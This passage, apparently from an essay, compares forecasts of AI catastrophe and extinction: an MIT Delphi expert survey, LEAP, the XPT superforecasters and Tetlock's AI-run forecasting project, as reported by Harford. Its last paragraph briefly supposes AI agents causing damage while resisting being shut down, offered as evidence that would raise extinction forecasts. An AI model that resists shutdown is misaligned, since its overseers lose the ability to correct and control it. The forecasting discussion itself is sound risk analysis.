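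Another panel shows how much forecasts depend on the threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, compared with LEAP's 1% under rapid progress. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so someone could accept these forecasts and still agree with the XPT's superforecasters about extinction.

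Tetlock has also joined a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters that would kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These limits are too loose to favour either of the XPT's groups. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes the arguments and estimates of both sides.

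Harford sees more promise in the smaller disasters, because people can observe how often they happen and might learn something about the larger ones. How much depends on whether the smaller and larger disasters have the same causes. If AI agents often caused damage while resisting attempts to shut them down, superforecasters would have a strong reason to raise their forecasts of extinction. But an AI error that cut off a city's electricity might cost as much money without making it more likely that AI would turn against humanity.
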